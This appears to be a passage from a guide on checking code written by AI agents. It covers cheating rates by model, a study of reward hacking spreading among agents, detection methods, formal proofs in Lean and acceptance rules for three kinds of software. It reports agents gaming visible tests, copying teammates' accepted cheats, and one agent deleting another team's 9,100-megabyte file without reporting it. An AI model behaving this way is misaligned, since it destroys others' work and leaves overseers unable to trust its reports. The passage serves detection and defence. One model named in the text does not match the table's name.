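How often agents cheat depends heavily on the model. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* defines the rate as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines Gray Swan's figures with those from Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

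| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In one scenario, an agent had to free space in a shared store of compiled files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion. An agent cleaning up a bank's old data sets could do similar damage.

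Claude Opus 5.5 had a cheating rate of 4.1%, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences between models mean little, but the difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be chance. The rates don't predict how often an agent will cheat on a given team's work, which may offer more or fewer shortcuts, and they don't show whether agents cheat more in languages they know poorly.

The four open models in the test cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs, which is particularly relevant to a company that keeps its code in-house. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) lists models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot among the worst performers. A team that trains an open model on a private language may need stricter checks than one that uses a leading closed model.

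Instructions and shared files also affect cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. Most agents that saw a cheat labeled as rejected still copied it.

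Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem. Given an empty record of earlier submissions for that problem, 70% of them cheated again, compared with 32% of agents whose previous record had also been empty. A team should therefore delete a rejected cheat from the shared project and its history, and start the next attempt in a new session. Leaving the cheat in place with a comment such as "do not do this" may well lead other agents to copy it.

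Some forms of cheating are easy to detect. The team can run the final tests from a copy that the agent could never change, list every edit to a test file, and search the program for values that appear in the visible tests. If the program passes 99% of the visible tests and 70% of similar hidden tests, someone should read the code before asking for another revision.

### What a complete checker makes possible

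Every test covers only some of the possible inputs. A formal proof can cover all of them, provided someone has stated exactly what has to be true. For example, on November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was found with Claude and consisted of 17 million lines in the proof language Lean. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that it came without a paper.

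In Lean, each step of a proof has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small program called the kernel checks every step, so it makes no difference whether a person or a model wrote the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker took less than 28 minutes to check that proof. Reading it at 1,000 lines an hour would take a person 17,000 hours.

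The day after the release, the communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons:

- Experts had already examined the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib.
- Dozens of people had built the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement.
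- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check that compiled all 175,187 files and searched them for unproved assumptions. The results depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Lean has little public code compared with Python, so the proof is striking evidence that a model can write a very large amount of correct code in a rare language when a complete checker is available. Five days later, a version of 76,000 lines appeared, less than a two-hundredth as long, and Rubinstein's checks confirmed that one too. The kernel had accepted the longer version because it checks only whether a proof is correct, not whether people can maintain it.

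People still had to read the statement. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the twenty-odd lines that state the hypothesis and its extension to related functions. In two places, a strict inequality excludes known exceptions at the edge of the region in question. If it allowed equality, the statement would be false and no valid proof could exist. Making the statement too weak is more dangerous, because it can then have a valid proof and still not mean what people think it means.

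Software can also pass a check without doing its job. A payment program that never pays anyone keeps its debits equal to its credits. A sorting function that always returns an empty list satisfies the rule "the output is in ascending order", so the rule must also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

Few business programs have a specification like those twenty lines. Some of their rules exist only in the code, and others depend on a tax service or a clerk's judgement. Staff may disagree about what should happen when a customer closes an account on the day a payment arrives. Writing a complete specification would mean settling every such question, and the result could be nearly as long as the program. It would still not cover speed or ease of maintenance.

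Some tools can prove facts about ordinary programs. In Dafny, a programmer writes down what each function must achieve, and software tries to prove that the code achieves it. Verus does the same for Rust. Lean's project history lists Velvet, released in October 2025, which verifies programs written as a series of commands. Neither these tools nor the Riemann proof shows that an agent could verify a whole payroll system. No result of comparable size has yet appeared for business software in COBOL or another rare language.

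A team can still use proofs for small, critical parts. It could write the fee calculation in Dafny, prove that it follows the stated rule, and then test the COBOL version against the Dafny version.

Testing can sometimes cover every possible input without a proof. The payment field in the fee example can hold one billion different amounts. At a million calculations per second, comparing the COBOL and Java fees for all of them would take about 17 minutes. This would show whether the two fee calculations always agree, but it wouldn't check the files, databases and restarts around them.

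### Acceptance rules for three kinds of software

The amount of checking needed depends on how much harm a fault would do and how quickly someone would notice it. The numbers below are reasonable starting points, not industry standards.

A throwaway tool might convert one archive of old Fortran data into a spreadsheet. The team can accept it if it builds cleanly, its record counts and totals match the original data, and about 20 results, including the strangest records, prove correct when checked by hand. The tool should work on a copy of the data and have no access to live systems. Nobody needs to review its design. The team should delete it afterwards, because temporary tools often become permanent. If the team uses it again, the next set of rules applies.

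Take an internal service written in Racket that assigns deliveries to warehouses. If it fails, staff can do the work by hand for a day. The team should require all of the following:

- An independent person can build it from the written instructions.
- It passes every hidden test, or the service's owner has accepted each failure in writing.
- It handles at least 10,000 random inputs without a crash, a broken rule or an unexplained difference from the reference.
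- It copes with twice the highest load of the past year and recovers from a forced stop.
- A named employee who reads Racket has reviewed it and agrees to maintain it.

Teams will be most tempted to waive the last condition. If nobody can meet it, the team should have the service written in a language its staff know.

A payment system has to pass every check in the table, and an unexplained difference of one cent is enough to stop its release. People who did not help develop the system should write the hidden tests and run the final checks. The new system should then process real payments alongside the old one through a month-end and a year-end, while only the old one sends money. The team can use archived files to test dates outside that period.

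Every record has to match unless someone has explained the difference and the owner of the business rule has approved it. If three million records match, the true rate of differences is probably below one in a million, but only for payments that resemble those three million, so testing special dates and deliberate crashes matters as much as the number of records.

The new system can then take over a small share of payments, perhaps one branch or one type of transfer, while the old one stays ready. The team should practice switching back, including with payments in progress. It isn't ready to move to the new system until it can return to the old one without losing or repeating a payment.
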